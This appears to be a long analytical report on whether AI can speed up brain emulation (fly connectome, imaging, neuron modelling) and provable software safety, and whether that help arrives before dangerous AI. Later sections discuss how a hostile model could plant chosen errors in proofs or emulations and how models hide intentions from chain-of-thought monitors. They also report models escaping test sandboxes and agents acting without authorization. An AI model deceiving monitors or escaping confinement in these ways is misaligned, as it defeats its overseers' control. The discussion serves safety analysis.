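Janelia's forecast for mapping the whole fly nervous system was too optimistic. In January 2020, Janelia said it was on track to finish by 2022, but it didn't announce the map until *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), almost six years after the forecast instead of three at most. The team had Google's tracing software throughout.

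Accounts also differ on the number of connections, some giving 300 million and others 125 million. Software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal. Proofreaders have identified the neurons on both sides of only 40.1% of these connections, which leaves the 125 million that Januszewski and Jain report. In the rest, at least one side belongs to a loose fragment. Many pairs of neurons are joined by more than one synapse, so the final diagram has 25.6 million links from one neuron to another, averaging about five synapses each.

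A model built from this "complete" map therefore leaves out about 60% of the detected synapses. In test samples, 82% of the synapses the software detected were real, and it found 81% of the real ones. The false and missed detections nearly cancel out in the map's total, but they can still make the link between two particular neurons too strong or too weak.

### Preserving and photographing the tissue

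The Janelia team dissected hundreds of male flies, treated their nervous systems with fixatives and stains, and inspected each for damage. It examined the best 44 with X-rays and chose one. Selecting the best specimen this way is easy with flies but impossible with a particular person, whose brain has to be preserved well on the first attempt.

A heated knife then cut the chosen nervous system into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometers thick. In the microscope, an electron beam scanned the surface of a slab, and an ion beam removed the top 8 nanometers to expose the next layer. Each slab needed about 2,500 of these rounds. The scans produced 160 trillion voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

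Each microscope scanned 3 million pixels per second. At that rate, seven could have scanned the whole volume in about three months, but the job took thirteen. Most of the other roughly ten months probably went on milling, changing slabs and maintenance. Automation could save some of that time, but even saving all of it would make imaging only a little over four times faster.

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimeters, compared with 0.082 for the imaged fly volume. At the fly project's pace, one microscope would take about 46,000 years to image a mouse brain. The mouse schedule in the previous section allowed five years. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Wellcome's estimate assumed 20 electron microscopes running continuously for those five years, or 100 microscope-years. Each would have to image tissue about 460 times as fast as the fly microscopes did.

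Most of that improvement has to come from different hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues describe electron microscopes that scan with many beams at once, and X-ray microscopes that can image much thicker tissue. They also report that light microscopes have imaged whole mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes can, though at lower resolution. Swelling the tissue first can bring the resolution of light microscopy to about 20 nanometers, which is enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex. No one has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at both that resolution and that speed.

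Machine learning helps more after the images are taken. Recent methods can compress them by a factor of up to 128, which would shrink the exabyte of images from a mouse brain to about 8,000 terabytes. Software could also save microscope time by having the microscope scan everything quickly and then scan slowly only the places that are hard to trace. With the ion-beam method, the software would have to choose those places before the next round of milling destroys the surface.

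The five years for a mouse depend on the budget as well as the technology. A hundred microscopes could do the same work in one year, but someone would have to build and staff them, and Schons puts the cost of imaging with only 20 at $200 million to $300 million.

### What the pictures leave out

An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but very little about its chemistry. AI has partly filled one of these gaps by predicting which neurotransmitter, or chemical messenger, a neuron uses. The male fly team trained a network on synapses from neurons whose neurotransmitter was known from experiments. The network predicts one of seven neurotransmitters for each synapse from an image of the surrounding cube of tissue, 640 nanometers wide. The software then combines the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses, so a few wrong ones don't matter much.

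This method gets chemical information from existing images without a new experiment on each cell, but it depends on the experiments that supplied the training data. Serotonin and octopamine can both change how whole circuits behave, but the team had so little data to validate its predictions for them that it marked those results as "unclear" in the version it recommends to researchers.

Knowing the neurotransmitter doesn't settle what a synapse does, because the effect also depends on the receptor on the other side. Glutamate usually excites neurons in a mouse's brain, for example, but often inhibits them in a fly's. Modelers also have to find out:

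- how strongly each synapse acts, for which they often use the number of synapses between two cells as a stand-in
- how easily each neuron fires, which depends on ion channels that the pictures don't show
- which neurons respond to hormones and other modulators that spread beyond a single synapse
- how synapses change with experience

The last item matters most for emulating a person, because a model with fixed synapses could not form new memories. Researchers have begun combining wiring diagrams with other data to study how synapses change. Januszewski and Jain describe one such study, of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, and say it produced the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The study covers one well-studied circuit, and its methods may not carry over to circuits whose function is less clear.

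Some new maps include more chemistry from the start. Januszewski and Jain say that a forthcoming map of a larval zebrafish will show the structure and molecular type of neurons across the entire brain. But a type only describes an average, and two neurons of the same type can differ in the strength of their synapses.

### Estimating the missing numbers

When modelers can't measure a property, they can fit it, which means adjusting it until the model reproduces something they can measure. The simplest whole-brain example is a model of the female fly by Shiu and colleagues (2024), which uses the FlyWire map. It treats every neuron as a small container that fills with electrical charge and slowly leaks:

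τ · dV/dt = V_rest − V + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. All neurons have the same resting value, threshold and leak. The strength of the link between two neurons is:

w = ± W · n

The number of synapses, n, comes from the map, and the sign comes from the predicted neurotransmitter. That leaves only W, the strength of a single synapse, which Shiu and colleagues adjusted as one value for the whole brain.

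They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which other neurons fired. In real flies, they used light to switch the predicted neurons on or off and checked whether this affected feeding. Many of the predictions were correct, and the model also identified neurons involved in grooming the antennae. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal about simple reflexes.

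The model does much worse as a copy of a fly. Its neurons are silent until someone activates them, while a real brain is always active. The model also lacks hunger, sleep and learning. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation, and the table compares the fly model with the top of each scale.

| Property | Fly model of Shiu and colleagues | Top of the scale |
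|---|---|---|
| Connections | Proofread map of one fly | Complete map with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | Nearly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | Excitatory or inhibitory | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Learning | None | Connections strengthen, grow and disappear |
| Detail of each neuron | A single point | Separate compartments |
| Modulators | None | Several interacting systems |
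| Timing | Individual spikes | Microseconds or faster |

In Sanders's *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung jokes that the mapped fly "could live forever in simulation". The model preserves that fly's wiring but has no way to form new memories.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) estimated the missing numbers by training a model on a task. They built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-vision system, with 64 types of neurons. They gave all neurons of one type the same unknown properties, which reduced the unknowns to 734. They then adjusted these with standard machine-learning methods until the network could detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neurons to train it, but the trained network's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For example, the cell types known to respond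 to a particular direction of motion did so in the model too.

This experiment is the clearest case of machine learning replacing laboratory measurements. It worked partly because biologists already knew what task the circuit performs. Nobody can specify the task for most parts of a brain, especially a human brain.

#### Why wiring and a task may not be enough

Different sets of numbers can fit the same observation. Suppose neuron A fires 20 times a second and neuron B fires 10 times a second in response. B's rate might be half of A's, or it might be A's rate minus 10. If A speeds up to 40, the first rule predicts 20 for B and the second predicts 30. A second recording, with A firing at a different rate, would show which rule is right.

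Sometimes more recordings of the same kind don't help. If A and another neuron, C, always fire together, more recordings won't show which of them drives B. Someone has to silence A and see whether B stops. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore argue that modelers need experiments that switch particular neurons on and off, as well as passive recordings.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much recording a modeler needs. They created an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for the brain, and a "student" network with the same wiring but unknown neuron properties. When they trained the student only on the teacher's task, it often learned the task, but its internal activity differed from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons also matched.

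The number of recordings needed depends mainly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, and much less on how many neurons it has. If the activity of 100,000 neurons were mostly a mixture of 50 patterns, recording somewhat more than 50 well-chosen neurons might be enough. This is encouraging for large brains, where nobody can record every neuron. But the student had perfect wiring and the same kind of equations as the teacher, while a modeler of the male fly has 40% of the synapses and doesn't know which equations are right.

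#### Computing power

Running the equations is now a smaller problem than finding the right values to put in them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a simple model of a mouse brain in real time needs about 0.1 petaflops (100 trillion calculations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One recent AI chip can calculate that fast but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to eight chips. At the same memory per neuron, a model of a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, although moving signals between so many might slow the model.

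The AI industry has unintentionally helped brain modelers. They use chips that companies designed for AI, and the fitting method of Lappalainen and colleagues relies on machine-learning software. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the same assessment, concludes that the main barrier is "more and higher quality experimental data", not hardware or algorithms.

### Recording a living brain

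Most of the missing data has to come from living animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the amount of information researchers can record from neurons per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, mostly because of better probes, microscopes and fluorescent indicators. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, slightly more than 1% of the neurons in the mouse brain. If the number of recorded neurons kept growing at the same pace, it would reach the whole mouse brain in about another 16 years. Physical limits might stop the growth first, because light scatters in deep tissue and probes damage it.

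Those million-neuron recordings use calcium imaging, which tracks a slow chemical trace of a neuron's activity and often misses individual spikes. They usually last minutes or hours, and the animal's head is often held still. A model fitted to this data may therefore be wrong about fast signals, free movement, and anything that develops over days.

Larval zebrafish are easier because they are transparent and have small brains. Researchers have recorded from about 80% of the zebrafish brain at once. The ZAPBench dataset, released by Lueckmann and colleagues in 2025, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. AI models are given a stretch of this activity and predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The shared test lets researchers compare methods directly, which they could not do when each laboratory used its own data.

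A model can predict a brain's activity without emulating the brain. It may learn that one pattern usually follows another without representing any synapses, and its predictions would then probably fail if someone removed a neuron. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, such a model is a simulation.

Models that use the wiring have worked for smaller parts of the fish. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one that accurately predicted activity in a circuit that controls the eyes. A larger test should soon be possible, because Januszewski and Jain's team has released a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, which combines brain-wide activity and wiring from the same zebrafish. Modelers could hide the activity of some neurons and try to predict it from the wiring and the remaining recordings. If these predictions were no better than forecasts made without the wiring, that would suggest that the map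 lacked important information or that the models were using it badly.

### Simulated bodies and video games

A brain normally controls a body, and the body's movements change what the brain senses next. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a detailed physical simulation of a fruit fly that walks and flies much like a real one. It is controlled by an artificial neural network that was trained to imitate the movements of real flies and doesn't use the fly's wiring.

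This work will help anyone who wants to connect a brain model to a realistic body. It also shows that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated, since a network with none of the fly's circuits can produce it.

Demonstrations with video games provide even weaker evidence. A few days after the male fly map came out in September 2026, the developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of its whole network to the game *Doom*. According to IlSoftware.it, software converted the brightness and color of the game's picture into signals for particular visual neurons. The signals spread through the network, and the software translated the activity of chosen cells into commands to move, turn or shoot. When the player's character took damage, the software activated two dopamine neurons to test whether the network could learn to play better. Other developers soon connected the map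 to *Super Mario 64* and *Minecraft*.

A fly has no neuron for firing a shotgun, so the developer had to choose which cells would do it. Much of the behavior on the screen may come from that choice. If the developer links the command "turn left" to cells that respond to movement on the left, the character will turn toward enemies approaching from that side, even if those cells do something quite different in a fly.

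One test would be to shuffle the connections at random, keep the same inputs and commands, and see whether the character plays any worse. If it doesn't, the fly's wiring contributed nothing to the result. A clear difference would show that the wiring is useful for the game, but not that the network works like a fly's brain, because there is no data from real flies playing *Doom* to compare it with.

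### What would count as a correct emulation

Because the field still has no agreed standard for judging emulations, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend testing each model on neural activity, behavior in a simulated body, and responses to controlled interference. The last test is the hardest to pass by imitation. If silencing one neuron makes a fly stop grooming, silencing the matching neuron in the model should make the simulated fly stop too, even if the modelers never used that experiment to build it.

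Modelers would also have to decide how closely a model must match the original animal's behavior. Healthy flies behave differently from one another, and the same fly behaves differently from one day to the next, so no model could match every movement. A reasonable standard is that the model should differ from the original no more than the original differs from itself from one day to the next. A model of a particular brain should also resemble its original more than it resembles other members of the species.

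Nobody can apply that last test to the male fly. The Janelia team chose it for the quality of its tissue, and it died before anyone could compare it with a model. For a convincing test, researchers would need to record an animal's neural activity and behavior at length before preserving its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets with both activity and wiring from one individual exceptionally rare.

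#### The roundworm

The roundworm, whose wiring was mapped in 1986, ought to be the easiest case because its 302 neurons are the same in nearly every worm. Researchers now have about ten maps of its wiring, as well as models that reproduce some of its behavior, but none of these models is generally accepted as an emulation.

One reason is that the wiring diagram misses many of the worm's signals. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairs, and found that the responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

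Many of the worm's neurons also communicate through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so modelers can't simply use the equations that work for other animals. Even in this tiny nervous system, recordings have covered only about half of the neurons at once. Modelers have therefore had to guess many of the worm's properties, and different guesses can produce similar crawling.

The worm shows that perfect tracing doesn't guarantee quick progress afterwards. Researchers had its connectome for almost forty years while the other data remained scarce. The fly won't necessarily take as long, because the tools for recording and controlling neurons are much better than they were in the 1980s, when Randi and colleagues' experiment would have been impossible.

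### The stages that AI hardly shortens

Experiments on living animals are the clearest example of a stage with a fixed duration, because the animals' biology can't be sped up. Activating every neuron in a male fly separately, at one minute per neuron, would take about 116 days without a break, which is longer than most flies live. Doing the same for a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 133 years.

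Researchers can divide the work among many animals. They can also test one neuron of each type and assume that the others of that type are similar. The fly's 166,691 neurons belong to 11,691 types in the preprint's count, so testing each type for one minute would take only eight days. But the resulting emulation would represent a typical fly. A person's memories presumably depend on differences between neurons of the same type, which tests on other people's brains can't reveal.

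Validation has the same problem. A computer might run a model of a mouse through a year of learning in a day, but researchers would need a year with a real mouse to check whether the model had learned the right things. Preserving and staining tissue also takes as long as the chemistry requires. Imaging is easier to speed up, because labs can buy more microscopes, but developing a new kind of microscope took Janelia most of a decade.

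Zanichelli and colleagues hope that machine learning will reduce the number of experiments needed, though they do not expect AI to speed up the animal experiments themselves. In worms, zebrafish and flies, researchers can collect wiring, chemistry and activity from the same individuals. A model trained on these data might learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules. Researchers could then apply it to a mouse or human brain that they can map after death but could never fully record. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's work supports part of this plan, since it suggests that a few well-chosen recordings can replace many.

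According to IBTimes Australia, Gerry Rubin, who helped lead the male fly project, said that it took a team of 50 people and that he hopes a mouse will also need only 50. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost of mapping could fall from about $100 per neuron to about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would cost about $70 million, and that of a human brain about $86 billion.

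The forecasts for mapping rest on a long record of falling costs, but there is no comparable record for predicting a neuron's behavior from its structure. A method for doing this has to work first in one zebrafish, then in a second fish whose activity was not used to develop it, and then in a mammal. Each step needs new recordings from living animals, so even the research that might shorten these steps has to go through them first.

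## Whether useful help arrives before dangerous capability

Several of the hardest stages in both programs have no known method. Nobody knows how to model the people who will use an AI system, or how to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure. AI could shorten these stages only by doing original research, and some critics conclude that its help will come too late. Their argument has three steps:

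1. To finish either program soon, AI would have to do open-ended research, such as forming hypotheses, planning experiments and inventing methods in fields that have no textbook.
2. An AI system that could do this could also help attackers, design its own successors or outwit the people supervising it.
3. AI strong enough to finish the programs would therefore already be dangerous.

Dickson's 2024 prediction that AI help with modeling would come too late relied on a version of the first step. The argument fails for any stage that needs only a limited skill, such as recognizing a synapse. It is also much weaker if people can safely use a dangerous model's work. Even then, the help has to come early enough, because a tool that arrives a month before the danger is of little use to a program with ten years of work left.

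### Three meanings of "dangerous"

An AI model can become dangerous through misuse, automated AI research or loss of control, and it may do so at a different time for each. Misuse means that someone uses the model to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. Automated AI research is dangerous indirectly, because a model that does its developer's research speeds up the arrival of later models and their capabilities, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators don't want and they can't stop it. This requires both the ability to evade them and a tendency to try, so a very capable model may still pose little risk of this kind.

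Developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan stricter safeguards for models that reach them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one part on misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) and another on machine-learning research and misalignment.

Some of the work in the two programs is closer to these dangers than the rest. Verifying software is close to attacking it. When the Signal team put old bugs back into the code, its agents proved that the altered versions were insecure, and the same finding about an unpatched program would be useful to an attacker. Tracing axons through microscope images doesn't help with hacking, but working out how an unfamiliar neuron behaves takes much the same skills as AI research, since both involve proposing a mechanism, testing it and revising it.

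### Helpful results and safety thresholds

The table sets the main results beside the developer's own assessment of the model that produced them.

| Date | Result | Model | Developer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A tenth as many errors in tracing mouse axons | PATHFINDER | No threshold applies |
| March 2026 | Textbook of 500 pages formalized | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below the next thresholds for weapons and AI research |
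| May 2026 | Nine open mathematical problems solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro | At the alert threshold for cyber, below the critical level |
| November 2026 | Signal's encryption library verified | Gemini 4 Carbon | Its predecessor might be approaching the cyber and biological thresholds |
| November 2026 | Verified compiler improved and its proof repaired | GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cyber |
| November 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem formalized in 30 hours | Claude Fable 5.2 | Below the next thresholds for biology and AI research |

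The textbook counts as early help only relative to Anthropic's higher thresholds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, came out in November 2025, four months before the textbook project. The company released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company first used these safeguards for that model because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons.

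Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 did not cross the next thresholds. The weapons threshold is very high. The blogger dave-engineer (2025) notes in *claude opus 4.5 system card* that its definition includes raising a second-tier state bioweapons program to the level of a first-tier one, so a model could help a weapons program considerably without crossing it. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called keeping the model at level 3 "a non-trivial decision".

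Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, an early warning, for cyberattacks but did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google was less sure about Gemini 4 Argon, released in the autumn. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the company's statement that it "cannot rule out" the model approaching several thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight if it had no safeguards.

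The Signal team used Argon's successor, Carbon, before most people could. DeepMind announced the four-week verification on 10 November, so the agents must have started by about 13 October. Google first offered Carbon to outsiders at the end of October, and only to selected cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Ordinary subscribers got access in November, but only with Google's most expensive plan or paid developer access, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Safety researchers inside a company can therefore use a strong model weeks before outsiders, but so can colleagues who want to use it to build the next model.

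OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution in the model's system card. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the next level up. The compiler experiment with Astra is therefore the clearest case in the table of help from a model past a threshold.

Anthropic decided that its newest released model crossed neither its second biology threshold nor its threshold for automated AI research. It sells the model as Fable 5.2 and, with looser safeguards for approved organizations, as Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi accepts the biology decision but disputes the one about AI research. A few days earlier METR, an organization that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate was for a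 newer internal model, though thezvi considers it reasonably close in ability to the released one. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* adds that METR's figure has many uncertainties.

In every row with an assessment, the developer judged its own product. Three outside groups, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design, tested the newest Claude model before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but Anthropic made the decision. The thresholds also measure different things at different companies, so a model below one company's threshold may be more dangerous than a model above another's. A company may also apply stricter safeguards simply because it can't rule out a danger.

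### What the dates can show

Some useful help came well before the most worrying models. PATHFINDER did not need general intelligence. AutoReal, the small model that proved about half of the seL4 theorems it attempted, came out in February 2026. The largest results came later, from models near or past a threshold.

That order is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. Research teams usually pick the strongest model they can get, so the biggest results would come from the newest models even if older ones could have done the work. Nobody seems to have tried the Signal proofs with a model from a year earlier. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind is publishing its specification and proof. Another team could give the specification to an older model trained before the proof was public and use Lean to check the result.

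Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an earlier research version of Claude took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours. The newer model was almost nine times faster, but the older one had already finished the job. Anthropic may also have learned from the first attempt how to organize the second. If other proof projects are similar, a team that distrusts the newest model could use an older one and wait longer, except for stages that the older model can't do at all.

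### What narrow tools can do

A narrow tool does one kind of task, so it can help without adding dangerous capability when that task is harmless. PATHFINDER, for example, can't plan a cyberattack or train another AI, whatever its users want. But a program that only found flaws in software would be dangerous despite being narrow.

AI theorem proving has come to rely less on narrow tools and more on general models. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems in Lean, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). By May 2026, the company had built AlphaProof Nexus around a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its most elaborate version could also call on AlphaProof, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. That version attempted 353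 of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

The researchers then tried the simplest version, in which Gemini wrote proof steps and read Lean's error messages. It could also prove all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. They see a shift from specialized systems to simple loops around general models. Aarhus University, where one of the researchers works, also says the strongest systems for research mathematics are typically built on leading general models.

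This counts against the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI that learns mathematics and computer science but little about the wider world. Such a system would have to compete with general models that are already very good. It might still be good enough for routine proofs, and a team worried about the general models might accept slower progress to avoid using them.

In neuron tracing, by contrast, small specialist networks have so far done better than general models, easily beating two leading commercial ones on the synapse tests described earlier. AI companies train their general models heavily on code, which resembles Lean, and probably much less on electron microscope images. If they train more on such images, the specialist networks may lose their advantage.

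| Stage | What a narrow tool could do |
|---|---|
| Software and mathematical proofs | Many routine lemmas, but general models do better on whole projects |
| Proofs about neural networks | Calculate the bounds, for networks small enough |
| Specifications | Look for cases in which two drafts disagree |
| World models | Model parts of physical systems, such as the shapes of proteins |
| Neuron tracing | Nearly all of it, with people correcting errors |
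| Neuron properties | Predict chemical messengers and fit missing numbers to recordings |
| Experiments and microscopes | Run equipment and analyze data, but not invent new methods |
| Definitions of harm and standards of fidelity | Very little, because people have to agree on them |

Emulation could get further than provable safety with narrow tools, although its last stages would still need new science.

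#### Separating help from danger inside a general model

Developers can also try to make a general model less dangerous without making it less useful. Anthropic did this to some extent with Claude Opus 5. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model is weaker than the Mythos models at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. It matches or beats them on many other tests.

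Leaving out training on a dangerous subject worked less well for limiting ability in AI research, probably because that research consists largely of programming and reasoning. A company can leave out training on viruses and still get a model that writes good proofs, but such a model needs training in programming. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes the model's abilities in AI research as comparable to those of Mythos 5, although the company judged Opus 5 far from replacing its researchers.

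Another method is to restrict who can use the dangerous abilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has software that redirects risky cybersecurity requests and most biology research requests to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic lets approved organizations use Mythos. These safeguards could hinder brain emulation, because the strongest model might not answer a neuroscience team's questions unless the team applies for approval. They also don't restrict automated AI research inside Anthropic.

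### Help from a model that nobody trusts

A valid proof is useful even if a hostile author wrote it. Supporters of provable safety can therefore accept the second step of the objection and still use a dangerous model. Suppose a team suspects that its strongest model wants to cause harm, but needs a proof that an insulin pump never releases more than 2 units an hour. It could proceed like this:

1. People write the pump's program and its specification, and keep copies that the model can't change.
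2. The model looks for a proof on a computer with no network connection.
3. The team moves the proof to a separate machine, where several independent checkers compare the theorem with the stored specification and check every step.
4. The team discards the proof unless all the checkers accept it.

The model can waste the team's time by failing on purpose. To do more damage, it would have to find a bug that affects every checker. That is much harder than finding a bug in one, but the team can't ignore the possibility, since a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false proof in the summer of 2026.

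Checking the proof doesn't make the model safe. Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, but an agent may spend days using files and other programs to write it. During 2026, agents from more than one developer acted without authorization, in some cases against real outside systems. A team therefore needs to restrict what its agents can do as well as check what they produce. RepoProver's agents had no internet access and could run only approved commands and change only their own copies of the project. Gloeckle and colleagues introduced these limits to prevent cheating and accidents, but a team working with a hostile model would need limits at least as strict.

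Newer models may be easier to confine. Anthropic tested several in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computer environment, on more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the models could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. If that suspicion made it behave better, the 3.1% figure underestimates how often it would escape in real work.

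The method also can't prevent people from misusing the model. Checkable proofs reduce the need to trust the model, but a company could run it in isolation to verify insulin pumps while other staff used the same model to design its successor.

### Where no kernel can check the work

#### Specifications

Mistakes in a specification matter more when a hostile model writes the program. An honest programmer given the first sorting specification discussed earlier would almost certainly have sorted the list anyway, but a hostile model could write a program that returns an empty list when that would do the most harm, and prove that the program meets the specification.

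Reviewers who used AI to decide which CLEVER specifications to read would have missed four known faults. A hostile model could search for those faults, even though an honest programmer might never run into them. People may therefore have to review an untrusted model's program more thoroughly than a colleague's.

Letting AI write the specification as well would remove the protection altogether. In an interview quoted in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri compares this to AI taking exams it wrote itself. A similar problem can arise when AI describes existing code in Lean. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which is about using AI to discover algorithms, instructs agents to copy every definition from a named part of the code. If a definition instead follows the paper that accompanies the code, the proof may be correct without establishing anything about the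 program.

Untrusted AI can still help find faults in a specification by producing examples, such as an input for which the specification accepts a bad output. People can check such an example in minutes without trusting the model that found it. No comparable example can show that a specification has no faults. A team could therefore collect examples from several untrusted models and leave the final approval to people.

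This approach catches only faults that someone can recognize from an example. Metz notes in *The New York Times* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. A critic might describe a failure the designers missed, but the team would need a world model to judge whether it could really happen.

#### World models

A test of a world model covers only the conditions that people tried. If a trial of an insulin model enrolled only adults, it would miss any errors the model made about children. A scientist might introduce such an error by accident, but a hostile AI that knew the trial's design could deliberately choose an error that the trial would miss.

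A team could reduce this risk by keeping its test conditions secret and requiring a model short enough for experts to read. For a pump, a few pages of equations might be enough. A model of human society would be far too long, and experts couldn't easily tell which of its assumptions were wrong.

Even an aligned model may give poor research help when people can't check its work quickly. In one of Anthropic's biological risk tests, teams used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model. In the virus task, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cited work of little relevance and overrated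 the novelty of minor changes. If an AI with these flaws produced a large world model in a week, people could still need years to find out which parts were true.

Developers can also look for bad intentions in the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Google's safety team describes this as one of its most effective techniques. Argon can often hide its intentions from such monitoring when it has a reason to, according to thezvi, but it then does worse on hard tasks. Building a world model is a hard task, so monitoring might work better there than on easy ones. Monitoring is still much weaker than a proof checker, which can verify a proof regardless of its author's intentions.

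#### Emulations

People can estimate the error rate of neuron tracing by checking a random sample, as an expert did with 500 songbird neurons. This works well with a narrow tool like PATHFINDER because it has no goals that would lead it to put its mistakes where they would do the most damage.

A hostile general model could introduce a very small number of carefully chosen errors. Suppose it altered 1,000 important neurons among the 70 million in a mouse brain. A random sample of 500 neurons would have a 0.7% chance of including an altered one. Even if it did, the reviewer might take the alteration for an ordinary tracing mistake. A team can avoid this risk by using narrow tools to trace the neurons.

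When modelers estimate how neurons behave, different sets of numbers can fit the same recordings. An untrusted AI could choose a set that makes the model pass every planned test but behave differently afterwards. Modelers could hold back some recordings from the AI and use them as a surprise test. With a mouse, they could also run new experiments on the same animal while it was alive, as long as they had built part of the model from recordings before its death. With a person whose brain had already been preserved, the only surprise tests would come from recordings, letters or friends' memories that the AI had never seen.

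## Whether faster AI leaves these programs more time or less

A stronger AI model helps a provable-safety team write proofs, but it also helps AI companies build the next model. If it speeds up all the work on both sides by the same factor, whichever side would have finished first still does. But if the safety program has a stage that AI can't shorten, it becomes less likely to finish first, because AI speeds up everything else on both sides.

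### A race with a fixed stage

Suppose a safety program needs 12 years of work at human speed, followed by a 2-year stage that AI can't shorten, such as a trial or a negotiation. Suppose also that AI researchers need 15 years at human speed to build a dangerous system. Without AI assistance, the program finishes after 14 years, one year before the dangerous system is built.

Now suppose AI speeds up both kinds of work by a factor that starts at 1 and doubles every year. By the growing-speedup formula, the 12 years of safety work take 3.2 years and the 15 years of capability work take 3.5. The fixed stage still takes 2 years, so the program finishes after 5.2 years, about 20 months too late.

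The program would lose its lead even if the tools improved much more slowly than in the example. When the safety team completes its 12 years of work, the AI researchers still have 3 years of work left. The program wins only if that work takes more than 2 calendar years, which means AI must speed up the researchers by a factor of less than 1.5. In the example, the speedup has passed 9 by then, and the researchers finish in three and a half months. METR's estimate of the speedup for research inside Anthropic, about 1.9, is already above 1.5, though that threshold depends on the example's invented figures of 12, 15 and 2 years.

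To finish at the same time as the AI researchers, the safety team would have to complete its 12 years of work in the first year and a half, while the tools are still fairly slow. The AI researchers get through 2.7 years' worth of work in that time, so the safety team would have to work about 4.5 times as fast.

Rearranging the schedule helps more than most improvements in the tools.

| Schedule | Program finishes | Dangerous AI arrives | Relative speed needed to tie |
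|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 14 years | 15 years | Already ahead |
| AI, fixed stage last | 5.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 times |
| AI, fixed stage first | 3.6 years | 3.5 years | 1.12 times |
| AI, fixed stage alongside the other work | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | Already ahead |
| AI speeds up all 14 years | 3.4 years | 3.5 years | Already ahead |

In the last row, the program has no fixed stage and stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from a year to 33 days. That leaves little time to persuade anyone to use the result.

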